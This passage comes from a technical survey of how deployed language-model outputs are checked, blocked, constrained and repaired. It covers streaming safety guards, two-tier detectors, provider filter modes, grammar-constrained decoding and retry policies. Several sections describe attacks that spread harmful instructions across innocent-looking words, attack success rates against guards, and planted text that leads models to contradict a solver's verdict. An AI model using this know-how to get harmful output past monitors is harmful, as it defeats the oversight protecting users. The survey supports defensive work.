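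Checking less often also helps. PGuard can report a score every ten tokens, so the model writes at most nine more tokens before a given token is checked. Versions with a memory still update it at every token, so the next score accounts for the skipped tokens.

### Judging without the rest of the text

More accurate scores cannot fully make up for missing text. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a response containing the phrase "how to overdose". A detector may flag the word "overdose" when the rest of the response would have been about preventing one. A detector can also miss harmful text when a user tricks the model into spreading harmful instructions over many words that each look innocent, because the purpose may become clear only near the end.

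Wang and colleagues try to reduce the false alarms by predicting the missing text. A fast guard, based on the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, judges each token. If it flags one, a second copy of the guard with extra training predicts a summary of what comes next, reasons about the text so far and the prediction, and gives its own verdict. The main model keeps writing meanwhile, and the system blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". To train the second copy, the researchers cut responses short and had GPT-4o write the summaries and the reasoning. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the summaries with the real continuations, and discarded the poor matches.

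They also trained the fast guard itself to recognise disguised harm. With GPT-4o as the protected model, they compared the full system with the original fast guard and with versions missing one of the two additions:

| Version | Harmless cases wrongly refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original fast guard | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| Extra training only | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| Second check only | 7.1% | 17.1% |
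| Both | 7.2% | 12.5% |

The second check accounts for nearly all of the drop in wrongful refusals, and the extra training for the drop in successful attacks. The second check runs only after the fast guard flags something, so it can cancel a false alarm but can't catch an attack that the guard missed. With DeepSeek-R1 as the protected model, the full system reduced wrongful refusals from 19.4% to 9.4% and successful attacks from 8.6% to 6.4%. GPT-5 judged both outcomes. These figures are averages over tests full of sensitive questions and deliberate attacks, so ordinary conversations would give different rates.

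The prediction can also be wrong. A response about overdose prevention and one with dangerous instructions may begin with the same words, and no detector can tell them apart until the wording differs. Waiting for more text would resolve the ambiguity, but the user may be reading the response in the meantime unless the system buffers it.

### Passing flagged text to a slower detector

FreoStream uses a two-tier design, in which a fast detector checks everything and a slower, more careful one checks only what the first has flagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, a detector with a recall of 90% flagged 180 violations and 490 compliant outputs. If a slower detector confirms 95% of those violations and clears 80% of the false alarms, 171 correct flags and 98 false ones remain, so precision rises from 27% to 64%. The slower detector checks only 670 outputs, but overall recall falls from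 90% to about 86%.

Lin and colleagues tested this design with PGuard as the faster detector and YuFeng-XGuard as the slower one. On Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and responses, PGuard flagged 0.215% of responses. After YuFeng-XGuard reviewed those, the system blocked 16, or 0.056% of all responses. The slower guard therefore ran about 99.8% less often than if it had reviewed every response.

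They also tried the two guards on responses to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Adding YuFeng-XGuard raised precision from 95% to 100%, while recall stayed at 86%. The test seems to have been very small, since the published percentages fit a set of 22 harmful responses, of which PGuard caught 19, and a single false alarm that YuFeng-XGuard removed. The result illustrates the limit on recall but is weaker evidence of the gain in precision.

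AI companies already use similar designs. Lin and colleagues describe one at Anthropic, in which detectors read the model's activations and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and one at Google DeepMind, which passes on less than 10% of its traffic.

While the slower detector runs, the system can either pause the display, in which case a false alarm makes the user wait briefly, or keep displaying text and risk showing more of a violation.

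### From a flag to a stop

Reading becomes intervention when a program uses a detector's flag to stop the model. The same detector can be used in both cases. PGuard only supplies scores, and the company running it decides whether to record them, interrupt the response or steer the rest of it. Stopping the model doesn't change the tokens it has already chosen, but it prevents the model from choosing more, so the finished output differs from what the model would have produced alone. Whether to delete the partial response, try again or show a refusal is a separate decision.

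Stopping an unsafe response early saves computing time. Yu and colleagues found that SentGuard flagged unsafe responses after reading between 5% and 27% of the text, depending on the test set. Stopping there saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens. But stopping early leaves no complete response to audit. A report-only mode records the flag and lets the response finish. Running a new detector in this mode first lets a company measure the false-alarm rate per response before the detector cuts off any user's answer.

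Large providers offer blocking modes that differ in when the user sees the text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* lists synchronous and asynchronous modes. In the default synchronous mode, the service buffers one or more chunks of the response and checks them before sending them to the user. AWS says this adds some delay but is more accurate.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs prompts and responses through a group of classifiers. In the default streaming mode, it buffers the text, checks it, and either releases it or blocks it with an error, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The delay can be noticeable. A customer in the thread whose output kept stalling switched to the asynchronous filter and reported that the model then responded "in lightning speed".

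With the asynchronous filter, Microsoft sends the text to the user without buffering it. This is still a blocking mode, because the stream stops if the filter finds a violation. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, so a user could read 150 words or more before the stream stops. The customer's program then receives the finish reason "content_filter", and the customer still pays for the tokens generated before the stop. If the filter flags protected material only after the user has received it, Microsoft's copyright commitment to its customers may not apply.

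## Editing the output while it is being written

A system can restrict which tokens the model writes, or replace tokens already written, instead of stopping the response. The most common method is constrained decoding, also called masking, which blocks any token that would break a formal rule.

### Masking step by step

The rule is usually a grammar, a set of patterns that defines which strings are valid, such as all well-formed JSON records. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) pairs the model with an incremental parser, a program that reads unfinished text and works out what may come next. The system repeats these steps for every token:

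1. The parser updates its state, which records how far into the grammar the text has got. After "total": in an invoice record, for example, a number must follow.
2. The model computes a probability for every token, as it normally would.
3. The parser marks a token as allowed if at least one valid output begins with the text so far plus that token.
4. The system sets the probability of every other token to zero.
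5. It renormalises, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again.
6. It draws a token and adds it to the text. The output can end only where the parser accepts it as complete.

Suppose the model gives tokens that begin a number a combined probability of 0.6 at this point, and gives the other 0.4 to quotation marks and words. If "100" had a probability of 0.42, masking raises it to 0.42/0.6, or 0.7. In general,

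p_mask(t | prefix) = p(t | prefix) × a(prefix + t) / Σₛ p(s | prefix) × a(prefix + s),

where t is the next token, the sum runs over every token s, and a is 1 for text that some valid output begins with and 0 for any other text.

Step 3 can be slow because a model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, and few of them match the symbols of a grammar exactly. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a tool, GreatGramma, that works out in advance which sequences of grammar symbols the tokens can produce, so the parser has fewer possibilities to check during generation. The paper also reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs, so the guarantee of a valid result holds only if the software works correctly.

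### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking accounts for whether a valid ending exists, but not for how likely the model is to reach one. Suppose the model picks A as the first token with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If it then continued freely, outputs starting with A would be valid 1% of the time, and outputs starting with B 90% of the time.

| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid continuation | Probability of both | Share of valid outputs | Share under masking |
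|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

Both tokens, A and B, can lead to a valid output, so masking allows both, and the model picks A 90% of the time. Masking then restricts the model to the few continuations that make a string starting with A valid. But among the valid outputs the model writes without masking, 91% start with B.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define the target as the model's own distribution with the invalid outputs removed:

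p(y | x, y valid) = p(y|x) / Z if y is valid, and 0 otherwise.

Z is the total probability of all valid outputs, 0.099 in the example. To draw from this target one token at a time, the system would have to weight each token by c, the chance that the model would go on to finish a valid output if it continued freely from there:

p(t | prefix, y valid) = p(t | prefix) × c(prefix + t) / Σₛ p(s | prefix) × c(prefix + s).

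Masking uses the same formula but rounds every c above zero up to 1. Masking matches the target if, at each step, all the allowed tokens have the same c. It is harmless for the invoice from the first section because the model always copies the lines correctly, and once it has written them only one total is allowed. Computing c exactly is usually impossible because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation.

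Park and colleagues measured the distortion in a small test. They asked the model Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it wrote about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model starts with 0 about half the time, and masking then forces it to write 00000, which doesn't end in 1.

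Masking can make a model often write outputs that it would otherwise rarely produce. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes two letters and must not write AA. If the first letter is A half the time, masking returns AB half the time, even if the model would have written B after A only once in 10,000 tries. In longer outputs this can happen at many steps, and the effects multiply.

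### Rejecting whole outputs

Rejection sampling avoids the distortion. The system lets the model write freely, checks the output, discards it if it is invalid and tries again with the same prompt. Every valid output keeps its original probability relative to the others, so the accepted outputs follow the target exactly. In the example with A and B, this takes about ten attempts per success on average (1/0.099).

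The number of attempts needed to get an error-free output rises steeply with its length. If each token has an independent probability p of introducing an error, an output of d tokens has no errors with probability (1 − p)ᵈ, so the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − p)ᵈ. With an error rate of 1% per token, 200 tokens take about 7.5 attempts and 1,000 tokens take about 23,000. Checking the prefix during generation lets the system abandon a bad attempt early, which saves tokens but doesn't make each attempt more likely to succeed.

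### Learning from earlier attempts

Park and colleagues tried to get closer to the target without so many wasted attempts. Their method, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), begins as ordinary masking and improves its estimates of c with each output:

1. Write a valid output with masking, and record how much probability the mask removed at each step.
2. Work backwards from the end. The new estimate of c for a prefix is the sum, over all next tokens, of each token's probability times its own current estimate. Forbidden tokens count as 0, and allowed tokens that the system has not tried yet count as 1.
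3. Write the next output using these estimates as weights, and repeat.

Suppose that only one token may follow A, that it has a probability of 0.01, and that it completes the output. After the system writes its first A-string, its estimate of c for A drops from 1 to 0.01. The weights for the next attempt are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for B, so the system chooses A about 8% of the time instead of 90%. Suppose that B also has only one allowed next token, which has a probability of 0.9 and completes the output. Once the system has written a B-string, its estimate of c for B drops to 0.9, and the share of A settles at the correct 9%.

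Real grammars have far more branches, and each estimate stays too high until the system has explored the branches below it. Park and colleagues proved that the estimates eventually converge on the true values, but they call slow convergence the method's main limitation. They drew 2,000 outputs from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems. On one problem, ASAp gave the correct program 1,588 times and masking gave it 12 times. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times. Both methods were still far from the target on this second problem, and masking's bias happened to favour a likely answer.

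ASAp and masking solved almost the same set of problems overall. ASAp came closer to the target distribution in both groups of programming problems, but it produced correct programs less often in one of them. Matching the model's probabilities more closely helps only if the model assigns higher probability to correct answers.

Melcer and colleagues reformulate ASAp as rejection sampling with a memory. The system lets the model write until an error appears, removes the failed text from the distribution, and starts again from the beginning. It never repeats a failure, and the first output that passes is an exact draw from the target distribution. This works well if a few common errors account for most failures. If there are many possible errors, the system has to discover them one at a time, and the method is hardly better than plain rejection sampling.

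Later measurements confirm that ASAp can be slow. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) compares it with ordinary masking and SHIM, which corrects the mask's bias using a small predictor trained once in advance. On one database grammar, masking and SHIM took 1.7 to 4.0 seconds per valid output, while ASAp took 18.9 seconds. On the full grammar of the database language SQL, SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds, while ASAp took about 84 minutes for a single output.

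### Going back part of the way

Melcer and colleagues point out that masking and their form of ASAp can be seen as the same algorithm with different amounts of backtracking. When an error appears, masking removes only the last token, while ASAp returns to the beginning. Their own method, approximately aligned decoding (AprAD), usually goes back to somewhere in between:

1. Let the model write until the detector finds an error.
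2. Remove the failed text from the distribution, which lowers the probability of the tokens leading up to it.
3. Go through the failed attempt from the start, comparing each token's new probability with its old one. Keep the token if its probability has not fallen. If it has, keep the token with a probability of new/old.
4. At the first token that the system doesn't keep, draw a replacement from the tokens whose probability has risen, and let the model continue from there.

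In the earlier example, suppose a single bad token accounts for the whole 99% chance of failure after A. When the model writes that token, the system removes the 0.891 probability of A followed by the token. This lowers the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.009/0.109, or about 0.083, so the system keeps A with probability 0.083/0.9, or about 9%. Otherwise it goes back and writes B. If B's failures also come from a single token, the final output starts with B 90.8% of the time, and the true figure is 90.9%.

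The match is not always this close, because the correction happens only after the system encounters an error. Melcer and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. In one test they forbade every string starting with A except AAC, which left 19 valid strings. All 19 should be equally common, but masking returns AAC a third of the time. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.38 for masking, 0.15 for AprAD and 0.001 for ASAp.

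The difference in cost was much larger with real text. They asked Mistral-7B to write up to 200 tokens without using a particular vowel, and stopped each attempt after 2,000 runs of the model. Four AI researchers who had no other part in the evaluation rated the results, without being told which method had produced each one:

| Method | Quality, 1 to 5 | Follows the intent of the rule, 1 to 3 | Model runs per token kept |
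|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

All three constrained methods avoided the forbidden vowel, but masking often did so by misspelling words. With the letter I banned, instructions for tying a tie gave the cloth's measurements in "unches". Other outputs dropped letters or replaced them with Cyrillic ones that look the same. Masking blocks the vowel only after the model has started a word that needs it, whereas AprAD can go back and choose another word. ASAp scored low mostly because the limit on model runs often left it with only a few words.

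The methods differ much less when errors are rare. Melcer and colleagues also had StarCoder2-15B write Python programs while a detector looked for calls to functions that don't exist. In about 80% of the tasks, all the methods gave identical outputs. In the rest, 21.4% of unconstrained programs passed their tests, compared with 22.1% for masking, 25.9% for AprAD and 26.1% for ASAp. AprAD ran the model 8% more times than there were tokens in the output, and ASAp 56% more. Over the whole benchmark, AprAD and ASAp each raised the pass rate only from 30.6% to 31.6%.

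Another approach starts from a valid output and keeps revising it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) does this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that make random changes so that the results gradually approach a chosen distribution.

Undoing tokens also conflicts with streaming, because the system has to buffer anything it might still undo.

### Types and safety rules

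A grammar misses most of the errors in some kinds of output. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which only about 6% of the compilation errors in model-written code in TypeScript, a programming language, were grammar errors. The rest broke the type rules, which prevent mistakes such as treating text as a number.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) extends masking to type rules. Before accepting a token, the system checks whether the unfinished program could still become a complete program with correct types, and blocks the token if it could not. The paper reports that this more than halved compilation errors across several models and consistently increased the share of programs that worked.

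*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tries to enforce safety rules in C. Its system blocks division by zero, use of a variable before it has a value, and use of a null pointer, which doesn't point to a valid memory location. It turns the unfinished program into logical statements and uses a solver to check whether any safe completion exists. For example, if a program divides by a number that might be zero, no later line can make that division safe, so the system must block the divisor unless an earlier line has ruled out zero.

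In one task, CodeLlama-13B wrote a line checking that a list pointer was not null, then read from the list. When Maghera and colleagues deleted the check, the system blocked the bracket that begins the read.

Maghera and colleagues tested the system on 77 tasks at three settings of randomness, with 3,602 to 4,291 solver queries per setting. The solver usually rejected a bad token within 2 milliseconds. Approving a good one took a median of 1.1 to 2.0 seconds, depending on the setting, and 22% to 25% of queries had no answer after five seconds. The system let those tokens through because a later query might still approve the whole text. If a later query found a violation instead, the system could not go back and remove the cause. They don't report how many finished programs were safe or did what the task required, so the experiment shows that such checks can run during generation but not how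 much they improve the result.

### Rules about the whole output

Short fragments can be harder to check than complete statements. If a partly written program ends at the list index "i", the "i" could be a complete name, the start of a sum or the first letter of a longer name. The solver has to consider all of these, and Maghera and colleagues found that this ambiguity caused most of the timeouts. Once the statement is complete, only one reading is left. They suggest checking at the end of each statement when checking every token is too slow.

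A permitted token can also lead to a dead end. In C, "arr[0]" and "*arr" both read the first item of a list. If the system blocks the bracket in "arr[0]", the model can still turn "arr" into a harmless test of whether the pointer is null. With "*arr", the model writes the asterisk first, and there may be no safe pointer to put after it. Maghera and colleagues found that this nearly always made the generation fail.

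Some apparent errors disappear as the text continues. A Python program may seem to use a name that doesn't exist and then define it later in the same expression. Masking and AprAD both need a detector that flags a prefix only if nothing written afterwards could make it valid. Melcer and colleagues therefore designed their Python detector to raise fewer false alarms, even though it misses more errors.

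The order in which the model writes the fields also matters. If an invoice record lists the line amounts 40, 25 and 35 before the total, a mask can force the total to be 100. If the total comes first and the model wrongly writes 110, the mask has to allow it, because some set of line amounts adds up to 110. After the model copies 40 and 25, the mask forces the last amount to be 45 instead of 35. The record now has two wrong numbers, and it passes the sum check that would have caught the original error.

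There is usually no parser for rules about truth or tone. For example, nobody can list the tokens that keep a summary faithful to its source. Even for circuits, Hedayati Pirouzan's study suggests a format constraint would have blocked only three of the 33 designs that failed structural or simulation checks.

### Do constraints make answers worse?

Biagiola and colleagues retested the type-constrained decoder from 2025 and got the opposite result on working programs. They used the same six models as the original study and two standard sets of programming problems, ran each problem ten times at each of three settings of randomness, and stopped any attempt after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. These are the shares of programs that passed all their tests on the HumanEval problems, at the lowest randomness:

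| Model | Type-constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 46.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 72.3% | 82.3% |

The constraint helped the weaker models write programs that compile, especially at high randomness. At the highest setting, the share of CodeLlama's programs that compiled rose from 85.5% to 92.0%. But the constraint did not lead to more programs that worked.

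Biagiola and colleagues blame the gaps in the decoder's version of TypeScript. For example, it doesn't support calling a function that the program defines further down, which the real language allows. In one problem, the model began to call isPalindrome, a function it would have defined later. The mask blocked the name after "is", so the model wrote isNaN, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, a forced choice like this sent the model into a loop that lasted until its time or tokens ran out.

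The decoder's checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without constraints, a false-alarm rate of 23%. In read-only checking, a false alarm holds back a good program that someone can still inspect, whereas in masking it prevents the model from writing that program.

Timeouts explain only part of the loss, because they affected 3.5% of Qwen's constrained outputs in the table while its two scores differ by ten points. Training the models to write programs that the checker accepts narrowed the gap. Qwen's constrained score rose to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% that the retrained model scored without constraints.

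To test the explanation, Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files with a grammar they could implement in full. They then removed permitted features one at a time. The table gives the share of files that exactly matched the reference answer:

| Constraint | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
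| Comments forbidden | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| All optional spaces forbidden | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Space before "=" forbidden | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar greatly helped the smallest model, which made many format errors without it. It made no difference to the largest model, which made almost no format errors anyway. Forbidding comments had no effect either. But forbidding a single optional space reduced the largest model's score by 97%, even though every file can be written without that space. About 97% of its outputs under that rule ran out of time or tokens. The time limit was 60 seconds, so a longer one might have let some of them finish.

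These results support using constraints that accept everything the real format accepts, particularly for weaker models. They also suggest first testing a constraint as a read-only detector on outputs known to be good, because the mask would block any output the detector flags. The experiments cover code and configuration files, so they don't settle whether requiring a format makes a model worse at reasoning or answering questions.

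### Masking or checking and resampling

In the table below, resampling means rejection sampling with an unchanged prompt, not repair with an error message.

| | Masking | Checking and resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output guaranteed to be valid? | Yes, for the rule that the parser enforces, if the output finishes and the software has no bugs | Every accepted output passes the check, but the system may run out of attempts |
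| Does it keep the model's distribution over valid outputs? | Usually not | Yes |
| Cost | One generation, plus the parser's work at every token | An average of 1/Z generations |
| Access to the model | Token probabilities, or a provider that offers masking | The finished text |
| Does the model's failure rate stay visible? | Not from the outputs alone | Yes, if the system logs every attempt |

The guarantee has practical limits. Even with the complete TOML grammar, 13% of Gemma-2-2B's files were invalid, mostly because the model reached the token limit before finishing. The grammar also cannot prevent a file from using the same key twice, which TOML forbids.

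A company can combine the two methods, for instance by using a mask to enforce the JSON format of an invoice record and checking the sum once the record is finished. This avoids wasting attempts on missing brackets, and the mask never has to force the model to write a particular number.

With masking, every finished output obeys the rule, so the outputs don't show how often the model would fail without the mask. The system can estimate this rate by logging how much probability the mask leaves at each step. The product of these amounts over an output is that output's weight, and the average weight over many masked outputs estimates Z, the model's own chance of writing a valid output. In the example with A and B, 90% of masked outputs are A-strings, with an average weight of 0.01, and 10% are B-strings, with an average weight of 0.9. The overall average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, so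 the model would fail about 90% of the time without the mask. For long outputs, the estimate can depend heavily on a few outputs with large weights, so it may take a large sample to be reliable.

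## What can be done after a flag

Masking can't prevent every violation, so an engineer also has to decide what happens when a detector flags a finished output. This involves seven choices. For the invoice record, they might look like this:

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a repair | Any mismatch in the sum | Two or more violations |
| What the detector passes on | "Lines sum to 100, stated total 110" | Pass or fail |
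| How much the repairer may edit | The total | The whole record |
| Who repairs | A fixed program | The same model, another model or a person |
| What the acceptance check tests | The sum rule again | The sum rule and a comparison with the scan |
| How many attempts it gets | One | Three |
| What the system releases if they all fail | Nothing | The original or the last attempt |

The choices of detector, repairer and acceptance check affect one another. If the detector reports only pass or fail, the repairer has no information about what to correct, so the system can do little except withhold the output or try again. An acceptance check that only repeats the original check will miss whatever the original missed.

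### From logging to regenerating

Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions*, part of the manual for an open-source Python package, lists eight actions that a developer can attach to a rule. The manual demonstrates them on a toy detector that looks for two swear words and finds one in the output "damn you!":

| Action | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| noop | Logs the failure | "damn you!" |
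| exception | Raises an error for the surrounding program to handle | An error |
| refrain | Withholds the whole output | Nothing |
| filter | Drops the field that failed and keeps the rest of the record | Nothing, since there is only one value |
| fix | Uses a replacement that the detector has computed | "you!" |
| fix_reask | Applies the fix, checks again, and asks the model only if that fails | "you!" |
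| reask | Sends the model the error message and asks for a new answer | A new answer |
| custom | Runs the developer's own function | Up to the developer |

Logging records the violation and leaves the output unchanged. Withholding the output keeps the violation from reaching the user, but it also removes the parts that were right. AWS's content filters withhold a response by replacing it with a standard message, according to *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Raising an exception also withholds the output, but it lets the surrounding program decide what to do based on which rule failed. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions over automatic fixes or re-asking the model once an application becomes complex. Of Guardrails AI's built-in actions, only logging and exceptions work on streamed text.

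Deleting only the faulty part of an output preserves the rest. This is easy in a record, where each field is separate, but harder in prose, where a single sentence may contain both a true statement and a false one.

A deterministic fix changes the output by a fixed rule, so the same input always gives the same result. For example, Guardrails AI's fix for personal data replaces a name and an email address with the placeholders PERSON and EMAIL_ADDRESS. This works well because the program doesn't need to know a correct value. But a fixed rule can also do damage. The fix for swear words deletes banned words even when they are part of longer words, so it would turn "a damning report" into "a ing report".

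A repairer with access to a source can copy the correct value from it, provided the source is accurate. Microsoft offers a correction feature that compares a response with source text the customer supplies. In Microsoft's example, the response gives a product's version as 2.1 and the source gives 2.2, so the feature changes the response to 2.2.

Other repairs need a language model. A local rewrite changes only the flagged passage, while a full regeneration replaces the whole output and may change parts that were correct. *Retry Mechanisms*, the manual for the Python package Instructor, describes adding the error message to the prompt before regenerating.

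Cohere's *Validating Outputs* gives an example where a model turns a doctor's note into a record. The note describes a rash on the patient's "face & hair". The model gave the affected area as "Face & Head", but the schema allows only one of "Head", "Face", "Neck" or "Chest". After an error message, the model changed the area to "Face". The new record passes the check but leaves out the rash in the patient's hair.

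The model could have made a better repair by listing the rash twice, because the schema allows any number of symptoms, each with its own area. But the error message only listed the permitted values. The re-ask prompt that Cohere prints contains the faulty record, the error message and the required format, but not the doctor's note, so the model could not check its correction against the original.

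The system can also send the task to a different model, which may help if the first one consistently fails on certain inputs. Pydantic's *Retries*, which documents a Python framework for building AI agents, describes sending the same request to another model when the first one fails, and recommends this mainly for provider outages.

Some flagged answers can't be fixed without information that only the user has. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks never block or change an answer, so the customer's application has to act on the findings. If the answer is ambiguous, or could be true or false depending on something it leaves out, AWS suggests asking the user for clarification. For other faults, AWS suggests having the model rewrite the answer using the findings, then checking it again.

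### The smallest valid edit

When a grammar defines what is valid, a program can work out every small repair. Considine (2025), in *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection*, does this for computer programs with syntax errors. The method starts with a broken string and a maximum number of edits, d, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol. The possible repairs are the strings that belong to both of two sets:

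repairs = {valid strings} ∩ {strings within d edits of the broken one}.

For example, suppose the grammar accepts only balanced brackets and the broken string is "())". With one edit, there are three valid repairs: "()", "(())" and "()()".

Considine computes this set without testing strings one at a time, then uses language models to rank the candidates by how natural they look. Every candidate is valid, and the set includes the text the programmer intended if that text is within d edits, but the ranking can still put the wrong candidate first. The tool took less than a second on real Python errors that needed up to three edits in snippets of up to 80 symbols. Its first suggestion was correct up to five times as often as those of earlier tools with similar computing resources.

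A grammar can show that a number is missing but not which number it should be, so the tool inserts placeholders for new names, numbers and pieces of text.

The smallest edit isn't always the right one. In the invoice record with a total of 110, lowering the total or raising any one of the three lines by 10 would fix the mismatch with a single change, so minimising edits doesn't determine which repair is correct.

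### Correcting only after two violations

If every flag triggers a repair, false alarms will trigger repairs too. To limit this, the system in *Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrects an answer only if its checks find at least two violations. The system answers questions about long documents full of rules. A language model first turns the rules into a checklist and writes short programs to check some of them. It then drafts an answer, and the programs check the draft.

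Suppose there are ten checks, each with an independent 2% chance of flagging a correct answer. The chance of at least one false alarm is 18%, but the chance of two or more is only 1.6%. However, one badly written check might report several false violations at once, which would make a rule that requires two or more violations before acting less effective.

The rule also leaves an answer unchanged if the checks find only one violation, even a real one. This matters in the test Qi and colleagues used, where each task has 5 to 20 criteria and missing one means failure.

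When the system corrects a draft, it gives the model the draft and the first ten violations, each cut to 200 characters, and tells it to make only minimal edits. The new version replaces the draft unless it is empty. The system does not run the checks again on the new version, so this rule does not support Qi and colleagues' claim that a correction can never silently break a good answer.

They measured the effect of each part with the model Kimi K2.5 on 1,899 tasks:

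| Version | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No checks on the draft | 372 |
| Checks run, but no corrections | 382 |
| Checks and corrections | 406 |

The checks can't have caused the increase from 372 to 382, because logging a violation doesn't change the answer. It probably comes from random variation, for instance in how the language model graded the answers. The further increase of 24 tasks is larger, but random variation may still have contributed to it.

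Corrections ran on about 62% of tasks, or roughly 1,180. Many may have improved an answer without making it meet every criterion. The net gain of 24 also doesn't show how many good answers the corrections broke, which an engineer needs to know to judge whether a repair is worth making.

### When the attempts run out

By default, Pydantic allows one retry, so the model gets two attempts. After a failure, the model receives the error followed by the words "Fix the errors and try again." If the second attempt also fails, the software raises an exception and releases no answer. Narrative, a data platform, allows ten corrections, so a failed run uses eleven model calls.

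A retry limit may not limit the total number of failures in a run. Pydantic counts failed tool calls separately from failed final answers, and it resets a tool's count to zero whenever a call to that tool succeeds. A tool that alternates between failure and success can therefore fail many times under a limit of one. Pydantic also keeps a separate count for each nonexistent tool the model tries to call, so a model that invents a different name each time keeps getting new attempts.

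DSPy is a framework for building programs out of calls to language models. Its manual, *Output Refinement*, describes a program that scores each attempt and stops when one meets the threshold. If none does, the program returns the highest-scoring attempt. This is sensible for a preference, such as keeping a summary close to 75 words, because a summary of 80 words is still useful.

Returning the highest-scoring attempt is a poor choice for a strict rule. Another of DSPy's examples requires a one-word answer and scores each attempt 1 or 0. If all three attempts are too long, they all score 0, and the program still returns one of them. In the invoice example, if every attempt had a wrong total, one of those records would go into the accounts unless another check caught it.

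### When detecting is already repairing

A program that checks an invoice's total by adding up its lines has already computed the correct total, provided the lines are right, and can write it into the record without further calculation.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, prove a similar result for systems in which a language model reports the verdict of a solver. These systems answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a design always meets a safety requirement, in four steps:

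1. A language model translates the question into a logical formula.
2. The solver decides whether any values make the formula true. It returns a verdict v, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", with a certificate that a separate program can check.
3. A fixed rule, ρ, turns the verdict into the answer ρ(v). Typically the formula describes a way for the requirement to fail, so "unsatisfiable" means that the requirement holds.
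4. A language model writes up the result for the user.

The last step can go wrong even if the first three are correct. For example, the formula "(x or y) and not x and not y" is unsatisfiable, but the model's answer to the user might label it satisfiable, particularly if someone has planted misleading text in the model's input.

A perfect monitor would flag every wrong conclusion and no correct ones. If e is the conclusion in the model's text, the monitor must raise a flag exactly when

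e ≠ ρ(v).

To compare the model's conclusion with the right answer, ρ(v), the monitor has to compute ρ(v). It could then also replace the model's conclusion with ρ(v), which would make it an enforcer. Conversely, a sound enforcer, which always gives the right answer, becomes a perfect monitor if a program compares its answer with the model's. A perfect monitor therefore exists exactly when a sound enforcer does. The link is especially close when there are only two possible answers, because rejecting "yes" shows that the answer is "no".

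The proof assumes that the formula represents the question correctly, that the solver's verdict is correct, and that the verdict determines the answer. The monitor must also be able to read the conclusion from the model's text. If the formula is wrong, the enforcer may give the user the wrong answer every time. The enforcer protects only the conclusion, so the explanation around it can still contain mistakes.

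A monitor that checks only part of a model's answer will miss some errors. Huang and Deng tested five open models on 480 cases with misleading text in the input, and the models gave the wrong conclusion in 61% of them. In more than half of those failures, the model correctly repeated the solver's verdict and then contradicted it. A monitor that checked only the repeated verdict would have passed these answers. Warning the models about untrusted text reduced the failure rate to 14%. Under the assumptions of the proof, an enforcer would reduce the rate to zero, because the model's conclusion would never reach the user.

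The equivalence doesn't hold for open-ended text, where a detector can find a fault without being able to correct it. If a news summary gives an arrest date and the source article gives none, a detector can flag the date as unsupported, but the article contains no correct date to replace it with.

A system with a perfect detector could repair an output by testing candidates until one passed. For a yes-or-no question, this takes at most two tries. A summary has far too many possible versions to test this way, and many that pass would be useless to the reader, such as an empty summary, which passes because it contains no unsupported claims.

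Huang and Deng conclude that a perfect defence is impossible when the verdict doesn't determine the answer, but this applies only to a monitor that has no other information. A detector that has the source article can still catch many faults, even if it can't repair them.

### Repairing unsupported claims

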